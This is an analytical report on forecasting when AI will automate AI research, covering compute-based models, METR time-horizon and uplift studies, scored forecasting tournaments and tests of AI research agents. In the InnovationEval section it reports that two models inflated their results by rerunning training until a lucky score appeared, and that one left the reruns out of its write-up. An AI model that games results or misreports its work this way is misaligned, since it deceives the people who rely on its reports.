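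uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (C / E)^v

C is effective compute, E is the value of C at which AI can do half the work, and v is how readily better AI leads to more automation. If C grows exponentially, so does (uplift − 1).

Kwa's model covers all AI research and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He assumes effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, and at that rate his range for v implies a doubling time of five to 14 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end of that range, which largely explains why Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research is as late as 2032. Kwa also deliberately assumes that AI never automates the last small fraction of the work.

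### How the medians have moved

These are the authors' medians for the Automated Coder, with the 10th and 90th percentiles for August:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | No forecast | No forecast | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
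| Eli Lifland | 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Three people using the same model have 90th percentiles 40 years apart, so the model leaves a great deal to its user.

The biggest change came in April, when the AI Futures Project accounted for METR's new task set and several new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

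The August medians are already out of date. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually close access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

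Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

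They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028. They also discarded every run of the AI Futures Model that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and the median of the remaining runs was February 2027. This last figure is the least trustworthy, because if almost none of the model's runs matched what happened, the few that did may have matched for the wrong reasons. The authors also say they haven't worked out why the model was wrong.

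The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced an earlier one and predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. A large part of the difference was that the group had come to expect less acceleration before coding was fully automated, but METR now says such acceleration is happening.

### Disputes over the method

The oldest dispute is about the shape of the time-horizon trend. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity. Some forecasters conclude that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. METR's data offer little support for this so far. In its March 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the record since 2019 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But a trend that is about to bend upwards would look exponential until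 it did. The assumed shape of the trend is the setting, mentioned earlier, that can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder by two decades.

Others expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post predicts that growth will slow once it is a large part, probably in 2026 or 2027. November's measurements show no slowdown yet.

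The forecast also depends on which horizon counts as full automation, and the authors concede that no finite horizon may be enough. If growth stays exponential, though, the choice matters less than one might expect. Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and doubling every 129 days, the horizon reaches one working month in spring 2028, one working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2029 and three working years in early 2030. Requiring three working years instead of one working month, a horizon 36 times as long, therefore delays the date by less than two years.

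The authors responded to both problems by relying more on uplift. They expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially too, but its endpoint is clearer and much closer, so the exact shape of the trend affects the date less. Kwa instead left out time horizons altogether and assumed no faster-than-exponential growth in ability. His model still reaches 99% automation in the early 2030s in most runs.

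In August, the three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out the answers, and it made him slightly more confident. The authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift numbers.

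Even if the guesses are honest, the agreement is weak evidence because the three methods share projections of computing power and a mechanism for AI speeding up research. The same person also guesses the remaining inputs for all three. If the shared part is wrong, all three will be wrong. Something like that may have happened within three months, when METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model.

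Lifland himself points out that the model assumes training data improve in step with software. If good data are harder to get than that, especially where AI can't generate its own, the true dates are later than the model's. He thinks this would push his forecast back only a little.

### The case for later dates

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) discusses the view that data are a much bigger obstacle. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but later became less comfortable with them.

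His first objection concerns the step from an AI that can do AI research to one that can do everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually say that AI companies lack data from other kinds of work, and that even a brilliant automated researcher can't produce it by thinking. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their view, even if every number in it is right. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but hasn't made up his mind about it.

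He also objects to the numbers. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had greatly increased the computing power its researchers use for experiments, as distinct from training. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling that computing power relative to trend would by itself speed up progress about 1.24-fold. Tadepalli thinks an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should want to give them more of it. If so, AI contributed less to the speedup than METR guessed.

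He also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as they think. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. AI help alone would explain the observed acceleration only if it made them about seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a company in that position would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, and he doubts Anthropic's researchers would agree with that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies they work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 10% to 12% faster.

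This is the strongest part of his case, though the comparison isn't quite fair because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with a model less than a year old, and some of the total benefit of AI came before that. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much. In the simple model above, an uplift of 1.3 puts the Automated Coder about 30 months away instead of 21.

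His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have caught up with their rivals on public tests. If AI help inside each company now decided which lab was ahead, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because its internal models seemed weaker. He concedes that a gap in unreleased models probably remains.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the time horizon by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work followed the same trend, it would lag the tests by about 20 months. That would push the forecast date back but hardly refute the extrapolation.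 Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October, which is more damaging because no fixed delay will correct for it if the growth continues.

On the other side, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.) Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His own model gives a date after 2036 only if returns to software research diminish steeply and automation is also very slow.

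### Dates that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project's August and November forecasts assume that AI development proceeds at full speed, so their medians estimate the shortest likely lead time, provided the project is right about the technology. A government could sensibly use these medians as dates to be ready by, but shouldn't take them as the project's view of what will happen. The November post calls for an industry-wide pause, which would push the actual dates later than its forecast.

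The medians in the table are also harder to compare because, before August, the authors had not agreed on whether their forecasts should allow for deliberate slowdowns. Their published notes implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors were explicitly assuming no slowdowns. Part of the change in the medians between April and August may come from settling that question.

### Takeoff and the time between problems

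The dates so far are for AI that automates AI research, the first of the larger problems. Takeoff is the period between that point and superintelligence, and its length determines how much time people have between one problem and the next.

Suppose automated researchers arrive in the middle of 2027. If systems whose work nobody can check follow six months later, governments and safety researchers have only six months to learn from the first problem, and legislatures are unlikely to do much in that time. If the second problem arrives ten years after the first, the lead time from today to the first problem is the same, but there is time to study automated researchers, see how they fail and write laws about them.

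The models' forecasts of takeoff differ even more than their forecasts of the Automated Coder, and they rest on less evidence. In August the AI Futures Project made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding a delay it had overlooked. A better algorithm doesn't improve an AI's abilities until the company trains a new model with it. All three forecasters then used their judgement to speed their takeoffs up again, and Lifland and Halstead did so because the model leaves out AI that designs better chips. Halstead's adjustments illustrate the uncertainty. In a quarter of his runs he sets a six-month minimum for the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI, in case research contains delays that nobody has thought of. He also caps the step at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability.

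The length of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing between research options on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff, by contrast, found nothing useful among the evaluations that models designed for them. These results are compatible because designing a good evaluation has no answer key. If most AI research resembles P-Zero's tasks, takeoff could be over within months of the Automated Coder. But if most of it is more like designing evaluations, companies may have AI that writes all of their code years before they have AI with good research taste.

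## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

It is too early to check forecasts of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries a few years ahead. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to show who tends to expect too much and who too little.

### Predictions for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers. Half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030, and 90% thought it would arrive by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

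| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real problems in Python code | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
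| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast for the benchmarks was about right overall, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. It was nearly perfect for FrontierMath, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better on FrontierMath than any earlier model. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

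The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, since the companies' combined revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 86% of the ranges for RE-Bench did contain it, compared with only 58% of those for revenue.

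Forecasters expected public concern to rise about fivefold, and it rose by roughly half. Governments are less likely to use the lead time they have if few voters care about the problem. The measure is crude, though, because someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would do so for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance of happening. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. The ratings are weaker evidence than test scores because they are the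 company's own judgements, but they concern dangerous abilities that may arrive before AGI.

### Why short-range accuracy says little about long-range dates

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the 2025 results did not show which group was more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the group with earlier dates had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 and the group with later dates had +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

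According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, but people who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well.

A date for HLMI depends on how fast test scores will rise and how much progress towards HLMI high scores show. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil can expect the same scores as Lifland but think they show less progress towards AGI. If both predicted 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, both forecasts would be accurate, and an onlooker would have no more reason than before to expect AGI around 2031.

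We couldn't have learned much about people like Erdil from the survey anyway. Only a tenth of the respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so "later dates" mostly meant the 2030s.

Some people who expect advanced AI early have good short-range forecasting records. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These results are a reason to take their next benchmark forecast seriously, but much weaker support for their forecasts of superintelligence.

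### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament held in 2022 tested forecasts over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and asked them 172 questions. It published accuracy results in September 2025, when 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

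| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But the outcomes aren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores at once. If the Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three outcomes, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters made a serious error, but it may have been a single error about language models that affected all four forecasts.

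The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. One plausible explanation is that better software can spread to every user at once, while carbon capture requires building plants.

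Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the rule. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the rule.

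The tournament also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. We therefore can't identify the right probability of an AI catastrophe by looking at the estimates of the forecasters who did best on the first 38 questions.

### LEAP's short-range misses

LEAP, the institute's monthly survey, has produced similar errors. In November and December 2025, it asked experts to predict AI's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

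However, a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. On a test this short, solving two or three more problems can make an accurate forecast inaccurate.

The time-horizon forecast is better evidence. In spring 2026, the median forecast from LEAP's experts was that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December.

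The forecast looked low even without Mythos Preview. The median expert was in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, whereas METR had estimated 131 days in January. At METR's rate, 1.5 hours would become nearly six by the end of the year.

If the 80% horizon has kept doubling at about the same rate since Mythos Preview, it will be around 13 hours at the end of December, almost four times the forecast. This is plausible, since METR found in November that the newest models can finish tasks of about a working week. But METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, and the 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

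### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

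AI did it within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that they had verified it with several checkers.

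The forecast for 2027 will probably still score well, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute reports it. Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute first requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those conditions by the end of 2027. Mayland had noticed this delay and gave 2% for the end of 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

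Some of the panel's caution therefore reflected the procedural two-year wait. The 2040 forecast is a fairer test, because a two-year wait matters little over 15 years. The median expert still gave AI only a 60% chance of succeeding by then, and a quarter of experts gave it 30% or less. Many of those with low forecasts doubted the technology itself, writing that the problems needed deep new concepts or that AI would need a different architecture first.

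People who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within 12 to 18 months. A rival company was the first to solve one, 20 months after he spoke. Many forecasters discount such statements because company heads have something to sell. That is usually sensible, but in this case it made the forecasts worse.

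OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and says it solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

Relying on the forecasters with the best track records wouldn't have helped much. The institute had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some members of the public, and the more accurate ones tended to give AI slightly lower odds of solving a Millennium problem (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), a weak correlation in the wrong direction.

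### How *AI 2027* has held up

The best-known forecast that erred the other way is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group has graded the scenario twice by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace. A pace of 75% means the world takes 12 months to cover what the scenario covers in nine.

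*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, gave the scenario a first grade of about 65%. By August 2026 the project had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since the project had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025. These included one of the scenario's clearest misses, a prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%.

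The scenario was also wrong in these respects:

- **Help with research.** By the end of 2025, the authors thought AI was speeding up AI software research about as much as they had originally assumed it was at the scenario's start. They had overestimated the starting point.
- **The competitive lead.** They expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap was two months at most.
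- **China.** By mid-2026 the Chinese government was supposed to have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority. The authors think they would have heard if it had.
- **Public attention.** This was their biggest error among the measured predictions, and they made it in the same direction as AI Digest's forecasters.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's figure of $18 billion. Progress on time horizons by early 2026 was at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the underlying model implied.

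The authors graded their own predictions and had to choose which to count and how to average them. But they published their estimates, and their overall grade was below 100%, which doesn't make their forecast look good.

Events can run behind the *AI 2027* scenario without its authors' own forecasts being too early. Lifland's model at the time gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. He set his own median later, at 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. A superhuman coder could therefore arrive exactly when he forecast, yet years later than in *AI 2027*.

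Since then, the authors have moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In November, the group concluded that even its August model had predicted progress that was too slow.

Kokotajlo uses the grading as a separate forecasting method. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This is a useful check on the model, but it assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order. Actual progress could match the scenario on revenue and coding tests but still diverge from it when AI has to choose which experiments to run.

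### Whether to correct today's dates

Moving every forecast earlier by the same amount would be a mistake, because past forecasts have erred in both directions. Broad panels of experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Metaculus users' 2023 median date for "weakly general AI" was also too early, since it has already passed.

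Some correction to the panels' forecasts seems justified. LEAP's experts gave a median AGI date of 2050 before AI had solved any Millennium problem, and in the same survey they made a time-horizon forecast that METR's results nearly overtook within three weeks. If they expected software progress to slow sharply and it hasn't, their later dates may contain the same mistake.

The size of the correction is much harder to judge, because almost all the underestimates concern work that a computer or an answer key can check. LEAP's definition of AGI covers nearly every desk job, including many where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad, and few forecasts about that kind of work have been scored. The revenue figures suggest that AI is becoming useful faster than people expected, but customers can pay a lot for a system that still needs constant supervision.

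The AI Futures Project's forecasts have missed in both directions, so it is more useful to widen the range around its dates than to move them earlier or later. Its members overestimated some of 2025's progress and pushed their forecasts back, but progress then outpaced the new forecasts. A reader who had moved the dates even later at the end of 2025, to correct for the first error, would have made the second one worse.

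It helps to compare a forecast with the measured trend, as with LEAP's 3.4 hours, before adjusting any date. A forecaster who expects the trend to change may be right, but should be able to say what will change it. By that standard, 2050 is probably too late as a median forecast for AGI, though the record doesn't show whether it is five years too late or twenty.

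## Experiments and measurements that would narrow the range of dates

The benchmark results of 2025 did little to settle when advanced AI will arrive, because people who expected it early had predicted similar scores to people who expected it late. More results of that kind won't help much. To narrow the range of dates, forecasters need to measure something that the two groups predict differently.

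### What makes a result informative

Suppose a forecaster thinks it is equally likely that AI research will be automatic within five years (the short view) and that it will take longer (the long view). An experiment then produces a result that had a 60% chance of happening if the short view is right and a 20% chance if the long view is right. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the short view / chance on the long view) = 1 × (60% / 20%) = 3

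Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so a result with chances of 6% and 2% would have the same effect.

If the experiment doesn't produce the result, the forecaster should lower her probability for the short view. The chance of failure was 40% if the short view is right and 80% if it is wrong, so the odds on the short view halve and its probability drops to 33%. Before the experiment, she should give success a probability of 40%. Her average probability for the short view after the experiment is then 40% of 75% plus 60% of 33%, which is 50%, the same as before. She knows the result will change her estimate, but not in which direction.

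When a result is 90% likely under both views, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however impressive the result is. This is why METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled affected people so differently. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had expected roughly what METR found, and barely changed his mind.

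Informative evidence can also widen the range of dates, even when the forecaster reasons correctly. A forecaster might be 90% sure that a milestone will arrive between the start of 2028 and the end of 2031, and spread the other 10% evenly over the following 40 years. Her 10th percentile is mid-2028 and her 90th is the end of 2031. Progress in 2027 then turns out to be slow, which was three times as likely if the milestone arrives after 2031 as if it arrives by then. Her odds that it arrives by the end of 2031 fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Her 10th percentile hardly moves, but her 90th jumps to the end of 2055, so her range grows from about three and a half years to 27.

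### Measuring coding uplift

Coding uplift looks worth measuring. In Kokotajlo's simple model, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder differs by 20 months depending on whether today's uplift is 1.2 or 4, and two different methods have produced estimates close to those values.

In its trials, METR (2026) had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

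METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, equivalent to speed uplifts of about 1.2 (1/0.82) and 1.04 (1/0.96). Both confidence intervals include zero effect and extend to tasks taking 9% longer with AI.

METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

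In an invented example, a developer has seven tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 130 hours by hand and 69 with AI, an uplift of 1.9. If she keeps the last three out of the study, the measured uplift is 1.1.

Anthropic got its figure of 4 by asking its staff how much Mythos Preview helped them and taking the geometric mean of their answers, so answers of 16 and 1 would average to 4. The September 2025 figure of 1.25 was the median from a group picked from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project. Some of the rise could therefore come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

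METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. METR concluded that the survey was only weak evidence about the risk.

The trial and the survey disagree for several reasons. Anthropic's staff had a newer and better model. The trial lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, which lowered its figure. People badly misjudged their own speed in the first trial, and may still overestimate it. The two also measured different things. The trial timed tasks that people already meant to do, but a person who says she gets four times as much done may be including work she would never have done by hand.

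Kwa (2026) avoids both methods by starting from a count of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) then gives

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

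The estimate stays close to 2.8 regardless of how well extra code substitutes for a researcher's other work. If AI helps mainly with low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as METR's first trial weakly suggests, it falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

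This is the uplift for a researcher's whole job, and the overall pace of AI progress rises by less because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, described earlier, it would take an uplift of about seven to explain the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would therefore leave a lot of disagreement about dates.

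A better study would give everyone the same tasks and let everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes such a pilot. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason people refuse to take part.

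The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the total uplift from AI. Other trials could measure the rest. If one found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they are with no AI, the total uplift from Fable 5 on that task would be 2.7. The pilot also used a single task with a clear number to improve, the kind of work that suits AI best. To settle the disagreement between estimates of 1.2 and 4, a leading AI company would have to run such a trial on its own engineers, using its best internal model and a list of tasks chosen beforehand, including some that depend on judgement.

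Until then, the nearest substitute is outside access to a company's records. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Reviewers with access can also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but suggested that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

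### Tests of AI doing AI research

Some groups give AI a research project and evaluate the result, rather than measuring how much AI helps researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of improving a trained model. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

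Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore that its method made training much slower. Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. An AI researcher saves people much less time if they have to check everything it reports.

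The test compares AI with a human idea that worked, but most ideas for new training methods fail, and a human researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have found nothing either. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably memorised the paper, and they still couldn't fully match it, so thinking of the idea is evidently only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by building on a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but stopped after some bad results.

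In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used less well-defined tasks. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The people who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

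The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the best ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

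Before seeing any results, 12 of the study's collaborators made forecasts. The median forecaster gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, so most of them expected a rejection. The agents' engineering surprised them more, because nine of the 11 who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. For these forecasters, the rejections were a mild reason to expect automated research later, and the engineering was a reason to expect it sooner.

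An acceptance would have been much stronger evidence than a rejection. Suppose people with short timelines had put the chance of acceptance at 50% and people with long timelines had put it at 10%. Starting from even odds, an acceptance would have raised the probability of short timelines to 83%, while a rejection lowers it only to 36%.

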